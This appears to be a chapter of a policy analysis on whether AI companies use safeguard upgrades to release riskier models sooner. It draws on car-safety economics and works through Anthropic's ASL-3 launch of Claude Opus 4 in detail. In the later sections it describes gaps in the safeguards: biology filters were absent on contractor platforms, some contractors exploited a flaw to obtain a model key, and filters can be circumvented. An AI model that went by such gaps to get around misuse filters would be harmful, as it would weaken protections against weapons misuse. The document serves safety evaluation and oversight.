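California's first totals will be hard to interpret. They will probably rise for several years as developers learn what to report and search their records more thoroughly. They also won't include company names, so nobody will be able to match them to a particular upgrade. Regulators could make the figures much more useful by also collecting how many runs each developer searched and what share of known test cases its monitors caught.

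## Estimating what would have happened without the safeguard

Even a complete count of incidents would not show how much harm there would have been without the safeguard upgrade, which an observer also needs to know to work out an offset share. Economists have spent fifty years on the same problem with cars, trying to find out whether drivers take more risks when their cars protect them better.

### Fifty years of argument about cars

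In the mid to late 1960s the US government required several safety features in cars, including seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without such devices. The economist Sam Peltzman concluded in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that the rules had not reduced deaths, which means an offset share of about 100%.

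Peltzman argued that drivers trade safety for what he called "driving intensity", such as speed and thrills. LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, a textbook chapter, compares a safety device to a price cut, because the device makes aggressive driving less dangerous and drivers then do more of it.

The rules applied to the whole country, so Peltzman had no states without them to use as a comparison. He had to estimate statistically what the death rate would have been without the rules and compare that with the actual rate. His data on deaths over time implied that the rules had saved some people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths. His cross-section data, which compare places at one time, did not imply this. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman later called the paper "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo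 it. He still defends the theory and thinks the remaining dispute is about the size of the effect.

Other researchers soon got different answers. In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Robertson (1977) rejected Peltzman's assumptions, model and data, and argued that evidence Peltzman had left out showed the standards saving lives. In *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, Crandall and Graham (1984) found some riskier driving, but much too little to cancel the engineering gains. In *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, Garbacz (1985) ran Peltzman's own model on richer data and found little or no offsetting behaviour.

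Part of the difficulty is that roads, weather and laws vary so much. NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, allows a cleaner test because, as Russell Sobel told Insurance Journal (*Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor*, 2007), he and his co-author could follow "the same drivers, on the same tracks and in the same weather conditions" as cars became safer. *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) found strong evidence that drivers compensated by driving more recklessly. In races from 1972 to 1993, a 10% improvement in car safety led to about 2% more reckless driving, according to *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015), a post on a blog about the science of racing. Total injuries still fell, according to a passage by Sobel and Nesbit quoted in *Safer Cars and NASCAR* (2010).

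We can use these figures to estimate roughly how much of the improvement drivers offset. Suppose the safer car cuts the chance of injury in a crash by 10%, and crashes rise by 2% along with reckless driving. Injuries then fall to 0.90 × 1.02, or 91.8% of their earlier level. They have fallen by 8.2% instead of 10%, so drivers have offset about 18% of the improvement.

Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied a later period, when NASCAR introduced a head and neck restraint for drivers. They found more accidents on the track and more danger to spectators and pit crews, according to the abstract in *More Peltzman Effects in NASCAR* (2009). Some of the risk had therefore moved to people the device did not protect. In Formula One, riskier driving may once have cancelled the whole benefit of safety changes. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety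 Regulation* reports that changes from 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

Strong compensation among racing drivers fits Trammell's model, because a little more speed can win a race and fear of injury is one of the few things holding a driver back. A commuter gains much less by driving recklessly, so these percentages don't apply to ordinary roads or to AI companies.

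### How seat-belt laws gave a better answer

The most convincing road study relied on the fact that US states happened to adopt seat belt laws at different times. In December 1984, New York passed the first American law requiring people to wear seat belts, and every other state except New Hampshire followed over the next eleven years. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) used data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia for 1983 to 1997. The states that did not yet have a law showed how road deaths were changing for other reasons.

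Cohen and Einav also separated deaths inside cars from deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A driver's seat belt can't protect them, so if belts make drivers careless, deaths outside cars should rise with belt use.

The answer changed with the comparison. The table gives the estimated change in deaths per mile driven when belt use rises by a tenth.

| What Cohen and Einav compared | Deaths inside cars | Deaths outside cars |
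|---|---|---|
| Different states with one another | +1.1% | +1.5% |
| Each state with itself over time | −0.5% | −1.1% |
| Only the changes in belt use that new laws brought about | −1.3% | −0.4% (could easily be zero) |

In the top row, higher seat belt use is associated with more deaths, probably because people buckle up more in states with dangerous roads. Comparing each state with itself over time removes the lasting differences between states, but a state may still promote belts because its deaths are rising. The new laws avoid most of this problem because their timing depended mainly on governors' priorities and crowded legislative calendars. Cohen and Einav found no significant link between earlier trends in deaths and when a state passed its law. They think the mistake in the top row explains why some earlier researchers, including Garbacz in his later work on belt use, had accepted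 the compensation theory.

The 95% interval for the change in deaths outside cars is wide, from a fall of about 2.6% to a rise of about 1.9%, so some compensation is possible. But about 35,000 people a year died inside cars and only 5,000 outside them. Even with a 1.9% rise, the extra deaths outside cars would offset only about a fifth of the lives that belts saved inside them.

A safeguard can also do less good than expected even if people don't respond to it by taking more risks. Cohen and Einav calculated that raising seat belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the government expected more than 5,500. They attribute the gap to how the government measured belt use, not to careless driving. Similarly, if an AI safeguard does less good in use than in testing, the test result may have been inflated.

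Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced these results and added 22 more years, in which 21 states strengthened their laws. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt cut deaths inside cars by 5 to 9%, and the main estimates showed no evidence of more deaths outside them. But when the researchers gave populous states more weight, three of their four estimates linked strengthening a law to more deaths outside cars. Four decades of data suggest that drivers compensate little for wearing belts by driving less carefully, but don't quite rule out a larger effect.

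### What is missing for AI companies

Cohen and Einav had 51 jurisdictions, a good measure of exposure, and laws that took effect at different times for reasons unrelated to danger. Exposure matters a great deal on the roads because the amount people drive changes. LibreTexts gives 36,254 American road deaths in 1994 and 36,650 in 2018, but people drove so much more that deaths per mile fell by about a third between 1994 and 2017. AI companies rarely publish a measure of exposure comparable to miles driven.

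There are also very few companies to compare. Suppose one of three companies upgrades its safeguards and then speeds up more than the other two. Even if the upgrade had no effect, that company would have a one-in-three chance of speeding up the most. In a comparison of 51 states, the chance would be about 2%. Anthropic's releases did speed up more than OpenAI's or Google's after May 2025, but with only three companies this is weak evidence.

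Companies also choose when to upgrade, much as drivers choose their cars. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State and found that safety-conscious people were more likely to get airbags and antilock brakes. Such people crash less in any car, so a simple comparison would attribute the effect of their caution to the equipment. A cautious AI company may likewise adopt a filter early and have fewer incidents for other reasons. The opposite bias can occur if a company upgrades because it is about to release something dangerous, since the safeguard would then appear to cause the danger.

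Winston and colleagues adjusted for who bought the safety equipment and found that it had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. They suggested that drivers had used the added safety to make faster trips. That is possible, but their sample contained only 32 accidents with a possible or evident injury. Early engineering estimates were that airbags reduced injuries by 20%, or about six cases in 32, and chance could easily hide an effect of that size. A study that finds no significant benefit from a safeguard therefore hasn't shown that people fully offset it by taking more risk.

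A company can also respond before a safeguard is ready. Suppose its models improve by 1 point a month on some capability scale. In January its managers learn that a new filter will be ready in July, so they hire more staff and raise the pace to 1.5 points a month. An observer who compares the six months before July with the six months after will see the same pace in both and conclude that the filter had no effect on it.

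Compensation can also be delayed. A driver can speed up on the day a new car arrives, but a company may have to train another model first. The effect of a filter finished in May might not appear until the following spring, when the company will also have new chips, staff and competitors. Short follow-ups have misled people about road safety too. According to the post on NASCAR drivers, car insurance claims dropped by 40% for six weeks after Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967, then returned to normal. Deaths were back at their old level after two years.

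Finally, the companies don't make good comparisons for one another. Rivals copy safeguards, so a company that looks like a "no upgrade" case may have made the same upgrade a few months later. New research methods spread quickly too, raising everyone's capability at about the same time. Cohen and Einav had data on many states, so they could subtract whatever changed nationwide in a given year. With three or four companies, it is hard to separate a shared trend from one company's own decisions.

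### Competition that looks like compensation

A company that speeds up after improving its safeguards may be responding to a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han illustrate this problem with an online experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026). They paired volunteers, each running an imaginary technology company, and analyzed 2,888 choices by 338 people.

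In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player one step forward, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20% chance of ending, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won 100 units of play money, but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

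Lowering the maximum from 90% to 60% works like a safeguard, because it makes unsafe development less dangerous for the player. Against a rival who always played safe, a player who always chose unsafe development could expect about 12 units at 90% and 49 at 60%. If people compensate, they should have chosen unsafe development more often at 60%. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered this prediction in advance, but the two groups behaved almost identically. Players' general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices either.

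When the race was level and a player had just played safe, the odds of switching to unsafe development were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen it. The result in the paper's title is much weaker. After a round in which both players chose safe development, being one step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and by about a quarter in another (p = 0.113). Only the first result is significant at the 0.05 level. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe rival, being ahead was associated with more unsafe choices. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for all these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

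Suppose a company upgrades its filter in May and plans its next release for December. In June a rival launches a strong model with poor safeguards, and the company moves its release forward to September. An observer who looks only at this company will attribute the three-month change to the filter, though the rival's launch may have been the whole reason. Other occasions when a rival launched a model and the company had no new safeguard can help separate the two explanations. If the company also moved its releases forward then, competition is the better explanation.

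Both explanations can be true. The rival may have given the company a reason to release early, and the filter may have made an early release acceptable to its managers. If the managers would have waited until December without the filter, the early release counts toward the offset share, even though competition prompted it.

The experiment can't show how common either case is. Every player had a rival, so no group developed technology without a race. Players also risked only their own winnings, while much of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on people outside the company.

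### Three comparisons an outsider can make

The simplest comparison is **before and after one upgrade**. It assumes that the company would otherwise have continued on its earlier course. This is the weakest of the three methods because it can't separate the safeguard's effect from the effects of anything else that changed around the same time. An observer can test the method by applying it to dates when the company upgraded nothing. If those dates produce similar jumps, the jump after the upgrade is only weak evidence that the safeguard had an effect.

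**Comparing one company with another** removes the effect of changes across the whole industry. The observer subtracts the rival's change from the company's own, assuming that the two would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The result can depend heavily on which rival the observer chooses. In the capability series, Anthropic's gain per month rose by 0.19 points after May 2025, while OpenAI's fell by 0.43 and Google's by 1.05. Anthropic therefore sped up by 0.62 points a month relative to OpenAI and by 1.24 relative to Google. The comparison also fails if the rival reacts. For example, if the company's early release pushes its rival to speed up equally, the difference between them is zero even though both have become more dangerous.

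The third option is to **compare two dangers within one company**, one with a new safeguard and one without. A company might improve its filter against biological weapons and leave its protection against hacking unchanged. Its chips, staff, rivals and release dates affect both dangers, so their effects largely cancel out. This assumes that both dangers would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

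In an invented example, a company upgrades its biology filter but adds no new safeguard against hacking. Before the upgrade, the expected yearly harm is 100 units from biology and 100 from hacking. A year later, after the company has released a stronger model, it is 75 from biology and 150 from hacking. Assuming harm from biology would also have grown by 50% under the old filter, it would have reached 150 units, so the new filter halved it. A simple before-and-after comparison would show a reduction of only a quarter.

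The comparison still doesn't determine the offset share, because it removes the growth common to both dangers, and the upgrade may have caused some of that growth. Total harm is now 225. Whether the company used the improvement to lower risk or to scale faster depends on how much harm would have grown without the new filter.

| Growth in both dangers without the new filter | Total harm without the filter | With the filter and no other change | Actual total | Offset share |
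|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 | 225 | 225 | 0% |
| 25% | 250 | 187.5 | 225 | 60% |
| None | 200 | 150 | 225 | 150% |

The same figures fit a company that kept the whole safety gain and one whose filter led to more total harm. In the bottom row, an observer who looked only at biology would see harm of 75 instead of 100 and count the filter as a partial success. The added harm is in hacking, which the filter didn't cover, just as some of the harm from safer race cars fell on pit crews. An estimate of the offset share should therefore include dangers that the safeguard doesn't cover.

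Comparing the company's restrictions answers the question more directly than comparing the harm. Suppose the company used to wait eight months after developing an advanced ability in biology or hacking before offering it to the public. After upgrading its biology filter, it waits two months in biology and seven in hacking. The wait has shortened by one month for reasons common to both areas, and by five more in biology alone. Those five months are good evidence that the company used the filter to release biological abilities sooner. This method would miss any speedup that the filter caused in both areas.

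The main weakness of both versions is that real dangers rarely grow at the same rate. Hacking ability jumped with Mythos Preview in April 2026, so comparing the two dangers across that date would make almost any biology filter look excellent. The company may also have moved engineers from hacking defenses to the biology filter. The upgrade would then have made hacking more dangerous, and the observer would mistake that increase for ordinary growth and overestimate the filter's benefit.

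### Evidence of motive

The rows of the table differ only in what the company would have done without the filter. Its managers may have known what that was, so documents and witnesses can provide evidence that the comparisons can't. How much a piece of evidence should change an observer's estimate depends on how much more likely it is to exist if the safeguard caused the release than if it didn't. Suppose an observer starts with a 50% estimate that the safeguard caused the release, and that companies praise their safeguards at launch in 90% of cases where the safeguard caused the release and 60% of cases where it didn't. Such praise should raise the estimate only to 60%. A document that would turn up in 30% of cases where the safeguard caused the release and 2% of cases where it didn't should raise the estimate from 50% to 94%.

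**Written release conditions** show that safety could have delayed a model's release, especially if they name both the model and the filter it needs. But a company may waive a condition or meet it months before the model is ready, so the observer should look for a finished model that the company held back until the condition was met.

**Plans dated before the upgrade** are better evidence, because nobody wrote them to explain a decision already made. If a company had promised customers a spring release before anyone knew whether the filter would work, the filter probably didn't determine the date. The best plan would have two branches, such as a release in April if the filter passes its tests and in October if it fails. If the filter then passed, it brought the release forward by six months. Such a plan would also show whether the company would have delayed the model without the filter or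 released it with weaker protection, a question that arises for Claude Opus 4. Outsiders seldom see these plans. Anthropic's public roadmap gives target dates for safeguards but not for the models that might depend on them. A company could deposit its release plan with an auditor before testing a safeguard, much as Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions before collecting data.

**Securities filings** carry legal penalties for misleading investors, so a specific statement in one deserves more trust than the same statement in a blog post. Successive drafts can also show when a company changed its view, as Anthropic's did in autumn 2026. However, lawyers write the risk sections to cover everything that might go wrong, so a warning that safety work "may delay" products is almost useless as evidence. A sentence naming a delayed product and the cause of the delay would be valuable.

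**Staff testimony** can explain a decision that left no public record. People who resigned over safety may remember the worst meetings best, and those who stayed have jobs and shares to protect. Their accounts are more credible when they go against the speaker's own views or interests, such as when a critic of the company confirms that it held a model back, or an executive admits that a filter allowed an earlier launch. Accounts from people who took part in the release decision are also more credible than accounts from people who only heard about it.

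Evaluators with inside access can check dates that outsiders have to guess, such as when a model finished training and when its safeguards passed. METR had such access at Anthropic in 2026, but it was measuring the speed of research, not the reasons for releases. An evaluator could ask for the release calendar from the day before the safeguard upgrade and the one from a month later. If the planned dates didn't change, the safeguard probably didn't speed anything up in the near term.

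A two-branch plan confirmed by an outside evaluator would change a verdict more than anything else on this list or any of the three comparisons. The next strongest item on the list would be proof that a company held back a finished model until a safeguard passed, then released the model immediately. After that would come consistent testimony from several people who made the decision, followed by a specific statement in a filing. A company's launch-day statements should hardly change the verdict, unless the company admits something it would rather not.

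## Worked case: Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic hasn't published a two-branch release plan for Claude Opus 4. To judge what the company would have done without the ASL-3 safeguards, an observer has to rely on its policies, its reports and what came out over the following year.

By February 2025, when it launched Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic expected that it might need ASL-3 safeguards. A model reaches the relevant capability threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Sonnet 3.7 fell far enough short for Anthropic to release it under the older ASL-2 standard, but it had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic then decided to put ASL-3 protections on its next top model even if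 it hadn't established that the model needed them. It wanted the protections working before they became necessary, and it expected their first version to have faults.

Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the CBRN tests, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic launched Opus 4 under ASL-3 on May 22, 2025, while still evaluating whether the model needed that standard. The company said it might remove or adjust the protections if Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold. It released the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 the same day.

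In one trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and specialists graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25%, and people who could also use Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%. That is 2.53 times as high, just under the 2.8 times that Anthropic had set as its threshold for ASL-3. The score for Opus 4 had a margin of 13 points either way, so the true ratio could have been from about 2 to 3. Every participant also made at least one error serious enough to make the plan fail. Sonnet 4 raised scores by a factor of only 1.70, and Sonnet 3.7 by 1.53.

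Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that tests like these are not strong evidence that AI can help amateurs build biological weapons, because they arguably miss important physical obstacles to making one. But Epoch AI thinks the tests show that the danger is plausible, so it considers Anthropic largely justified in activating ASL-3.

Anthropic never settled whether Opus 4 had crossed the ASL-3 threshold. In February 2026, it still had "significant uncertainty" about the risk from Opus 4 and its successors, and it had kept ASL-3 for every model of similar or greater general ability. In September 2026, it said that Opus 4 had not been capable enough to meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. The ASL-3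 threshold is about amateurs, so that statement doesn't show whether Opus 4 crossed it.

### What the safeguards covered

Anthropic meant ASL-3 to prevent misuse of the model for CBRN weapons and theft of its weights. The misuse filters at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic wanted to stop people from getting sustained help through a whole weapons project, so it concentrated on universal jailbreaks. It did not try to stop every jailbreak or hide single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of sarin.

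Biosecurity experts had told Anthropic that making such weapons takes a long time and often fails, so an attacker would have to keep coming back to the model. This is a sensible reason to worry less about a trick that gets past the safeguards once. But Anthropic conceded in February 2026 that it couldn't be confident an attacker would need to come back, because an amateur might get a detailed plan in one session and then carry it out alone.

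Besides the filters, Anthropic promised to review conversations after the fact, pay outsiders who reported jailbreaks, watch black markets for more, and fix jailbreaks within days or weeks. By February 2026, it was putting less emphasis on the reviews because it hadn't found their results actionable enough. It also reported that fixing jailbreaks had taken longer than it had hoped. Parts of the package had therefore weakened since the launch, although Anthropic had improved the filters.

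Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. An employee who wants access to the weights needs a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. The company also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, though it described these limits as preliminary. Suppose a model's weights took up 1,000 gigabytes and only 10 gigabytes could leave each hour. A thief would need 100 hours to take them all, which would give the company time to notice. Anthropic had expected the standard to require 5 to 10% of its staff to work on security or related tasks, and at launch the figure was 5.2%.

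The security standard covers attacks by criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, as well as untargeted attacks by governments. It doesn't cover attacks by governments that specifically target Anthropic, or by about ten other groups with comparable resources. Anthropic reasoned that a model at this level wouldn't add much to what such attackers can already do.

ASL-3 also added no misuse filters for other dangers. Anthropic's policy at the time listed serious hacking as an ability that might require safeguards beyond ASL-2, but set no threshold for it. If Anthropic would have held Opus 4 back without the ASL-3 safeguards, releasing the model added some hacking risk that the biology filters did not reduce. The security controls helped more broadly, because a thief could use stolen weights for any purpose.

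### The promise to define ASL-4

In September 2023, Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4, the next level of safeguards, "by the time we reach ASL-3". To keep such a promise, a company must work out how it would recognize the next level of danger by the time it reaches the current one.

On launch day, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in the AI and politics newsletter Obsolete, reported that Anthropic had not done this. The company's policy named abilities that would call for ASL-4, such as substantially helping a state weapons program, but left most of the ASL-4 safeguards to a future update.

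An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Under that revision, the levels referred to sets of safeguards, and the company no longer had to define each level before reaching the one below it. After the article appeared, Anthropic added that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests to show that a model was approaching those thresholds, and that these were still missing. It also noted that Anthropic's main version history didn't flag the change, though a marked-up PDF linked from that page at the time did discuss it.

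The spokesperson rejected the suggestion that Anthropic could rewrite its policy at will. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep Anthropic accountable. This process makes a careless change less likely, but everyone involved belongs to the company or to a trust it created.

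A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked whether the company had technically kept its word, since it was only treating Opus 4 as if it had reached ASL-3. On that reading, a company could delay defining the next level while it remained unsure about the current one, and Anthropic was still unsure nine months later. Kaplan, its chief scientist, also sounded less tentative than the company's announcement when he told *TIME* that, according to its modeling, someone might be able to use Opus 4 to synthesize something like COVID.

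The promise no longer applied in May 2025, as Anthropic says, but its critics are right that Anthropic dropped it without drawing attention to the change. The change is weak evidence about Opus 4, because Anthropic made it seven months before the launch and checked that the model fell short of the ASL-4 thresholds.

### Which insiders the standard excludes

Anthropic changed the security standard much closer to the launch. On May 14, eight days beforehand, it excluded "sophisticated" insiders from the scope of ASL-3 in a footnote to version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025).

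Anthropic defines a "sophisticated insider" as anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. An ordinary engineer who is allowed to request access therefore counts as sophisticated, however little they know about stealing data. The only insiders the standard still covers are those who neither have this access nor can request it.

Anthropic says it will have robust controls against basic insiders and will strengthen protection against other insiders as it prepares for higher security levels. It doesn't argue that these other insiders are harmless, and its reason for excluding governments doesn't apply to them. A government may gain little from a model that mainly helps amateurs, but a disgruntled employee could pass the weights to amateurs or release them publicly.

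Some of the controls protect against these insiders anyway, since even an engineer entitled to request access needs a colleague's approval. So the footnote lowered what Anthropic had to prove, but may not have changed how hard the weights were to steal. In the forum discussion, one commenter said the company had quietly weakened its security, although Anthropic had announced the change. Another considered the change a bigger retreat than the one on ASL-4.

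That judgment seems right. Anthropic hasn't said whether it could have met the earlier standard by May 22. If it couldn't, the edit removed an obstacle to the launch, and the release was possible partly because of a lower requirement, not just the safeguards. If it could, the timing was a coincidence or Anthropic was tidying up before an audit.

### Eleven months without filters on contractor traffic

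In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that the platforms where contractors rate and test its models had run without the biology filters from May 2025, when the company first deployed them, until April 2026. The Next Web, citing the company's Risk Report, reported that about 50,000 people had access and exchanged around 133 million messages and replies with the models.

The cause was a marker meant for internal traffic, which turned off both blocking and logging. Anthropic could have found a dangerous conversation only by going back to the raw transcripts. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable attackers that ASL-3 is supposed to stop. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a job at one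 of these vendors testing the models for weaknesses.

To find out what had happened, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to read everything people on these platforms had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same systems | 757 | Not reported |
| Deliberate attack-testing exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
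| Everything else | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found a handful of conversations that could have served good or bad purposes, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The review is reassuring about the 62 transcripts but less so about the 378. If 34 of the 378 had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about 5% of the time. Anthropic also thought a malicious person could have used a job in attack-testing as cover. The conversations were short, but that is only modestly reassuring, because the contractors averaged about 2,700 exchanges each and a patient person could spread a long project over many brief sessions.

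Still, most people don't want to build biological weapons, and the review would probably have caught a blatant attempt. The gap matters more as evidence about the safeguard's reliability. Anthropic concluded that other similar failures were now more likely to exist. One had already been discovered on the same platforms, where a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work. Mythos Preview was accessible for about two weeks with no biology filter blocking its answers. Mowshowitz now thinks that anyone who claims to have beaten the filters may well have found a way around them rather than a jailbreak.

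Anthropic also corrected its February 2026 rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. It had rated the risk "very low but not negligible" without considering the contractor platforms. It now rates the risk at that time as "low", the same as its rating for August. With this correction, the ratings no longer suggest that the risk rose over those six months.

For its first eleven months, then, the safeguard protected less than Anthropic or anyone else believed.

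### What Anthropic could have done instead

If the ASL-3 safeguards had not been ready in May 2025, Anthropic could have released Opus 4 anyway under ASL-2, as it had released every earlier model. Compared with that outcome, the safeguards clearly lowered risk.

Anthropic could have delayed Opus 4 until the safeguards were ready, and nobody outside the company could have used the model in the meantime. Compared with that alternative, the risk that the model added during those months counts against the safeguards.

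Anthropic could instead have **released a weaker model**. This would have been easy, because Sonnet 4 was ready the same day and Anthropic considered it safe enough for ASL-2. Since the company released Sonnet 4 anyway, it would only have needed to delay Opus 4. It could also have released Opus 4 but sent its biology questions to Sonnet 4. Anthropic's policy allowed something like this, and the company did it for sensitive topics with Fable 5 a year later.

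### The one-in-nine calculation

The safeguards' effect on risk depends heavily on which of these would have happened, as an invented example shows. Suppose the expected harm from Opus 4 over its first year is 10 units if Anthropic releases it without safeguards and 2 if it releases it with them. If the company waits six months and then releases the model with safeguards, the public has it for only half the year, and the expected harm is 1. Sonnet 4's own risk is the same in every case, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

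Let *p* be the chance that Anthropic would have released Opus 4 unguarded, and suppose that it would otherwise have waited. Without the safeguards, the expected harm is

10*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 + 9*p*.

With the safeguards, expected risk is 2. They therefore lowered expected risk only if 1 + 9*p* is greater than 2, which requires *p* to be greater than 1/9.

| Chance of unguarded release | Expected harm without the safeguards | Change due to the safeguards | Offset share |
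|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.45 | +0.55 | 238% |
| 11.1% (one in nine) | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 25% | 3.25 | −1.25 | 38% |
| 50% | 5.5 | −3.5 | 13% |
| 100% | 10 | −8 | 0% |

The filter removes 80% of the harm from a given release in every row, but the same launch can greatly reduce risk or increase it.

An observer who thinks there was even a one-in-four chance that Anthropic would otherwise have released the model without the safeguards should conclude that they helped, because an unguarded release would have been much worse than the alternatives. Preventing such a release saves 8 units, while cutting a delay short loses only 1.

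The break-even chance is higher when the safeguard is less effective. Suppose that gaps like the one in contractor traffic double the harm from a guarded release to 4 units, and therefore double the harm after a delay to 2. The break-even chance then rises from one in nine to one in four.

The break-even chance also rises if Anthropic would have released the model unguarded only after deciding it wasn't very dangerous. Suppose Opus 4 was a quarter as dangerous in those cases, so that an unguarded release meant 2.5 units and a guarded one 0.5. The safeguards then save only 2 units each time, and the break-even chance is one in three. This is realistic, since a careful company is most likely to skip a safeguard when it least needs it.

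### What the RSP's wording implies about that chance

Under version 2.2 of the RSP, Anthropic had to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic couldn't show this for Opus 4, so although it called its decision precautionary, the policy didn't allow it to launch the model under ASL-2 that day. If Anthropic had also been unable to show that its safeguards met ASL-3, it would have had to restrict the model's deployment and further scaling.

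Taken at face value, these rules imply a near-zero chance of an unguarded release. With that chance, the safeguards in the example raised expected harm from 1 unit to 2.

There are two reasons not to go all the way to zero. First, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had the final say on whether a model had crossed a threshold, and Opus 4 had scored 2.53 in the weapons trial, below the 2.8 mark. They might have persuaded themselves that ASL-2 was enough, although 2.53 is hard to describe as far below 2.8. Second, the company could have changed the rule. It had narrowed the security standard eight days before the launch, and the following February it abandoned its promise to pause.

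However, the policy made a long delay unlikely. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic couldn't implement immediately, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures. These had to give the same assurance but could be quicker or simpler, such as blocking the model's responses, making the automated monitoring more sensitive, or using a weaker model for one subject. The company would have to withdraw the model, or delete its weights in the case of a security failure, only if the interim measures failed. Anthropic wrote that this "should rarely be necessary".

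A cruder filter was therefore probably the most likely substitute in May 2025. Anthropic already had prototypes that were hard to beat but refused too many innocent questions. If it had used one to screen biology questions, it might have released Opus 4 on the same day at about the same risk, but with many more innocent questions from biologists refused. In that case, the finished safeguards mainly improved the product, and neither lowered risk nor sped up the release.

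If an interim release carries the same 2 units of harm as the real one, the comparison depends only on the other two cases. The safeguards then lowered expected risk if an unguarded release was more than one-eighth as likely as a delay. This is the same ratio as at the earlier break-even point, where the chances were one in nine for an unguarded release and eight in nine for a delay.

A rough guess is that, without the finished safeguards, there was a 70% chance of an interim release, a 25% chance of a delay and a 5% chance of an unguarded release. Expected harm would then have been 1.4 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 2.15 units, slightly more than the actual 2, and the offset share is about 63%. If the interim measures would have been somewhat worse than the real ones, at 3 units instead of 2, expected harm would have been 2.85 units and the offset share only about 23%. But if the interim measures would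 have been as good as the real ones, shifting just three percentage points from an unguarded release to a delay, making the chances 2% and 28%, reverses the result, and the safeguards raised expected harm from 1.88 units to 2.

### The indicators and the verdict

**The safeguard itself** was a real improvement. Tests of similar filters on a fixed model had shown a large fall in successful attacks, and in February 2026 Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for the new filters that the public could easily find. It had originally expected such a jailbreak to be available up to 10–20% of the time. But the filters covered only one kind of weapon at first and missed all contractor traffic.

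**Release dates** provide little evidence about whether safety work delayed the model. The gap before Opus 4 was not unusually long, and there is no sign that a finished model was held until its filters were ready. This could mean that safety wasn't a constraint, or equally that Anthropic started work on the safeguards early enough to finish on time, which the company says it set out to do.

Anthropic gave all its customers **access** to Opus 4 from the first day. By February 2026, Anthropic was also prepared to exempt some users from the filters, including up to 10,000 at one life sciences company, a few hundred others, and government users with security clearances. These users had gone through vetting, and many have good reasons to ask about dangerous biology, but each exemption slightly weakens the protection.

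The best evidence on the other side is that Anthropic narrowed the security standard just before launching the first model subject to it. This evidence would be much stronger if anyone had shown that Anthropic had failed to meet the earlier standard.

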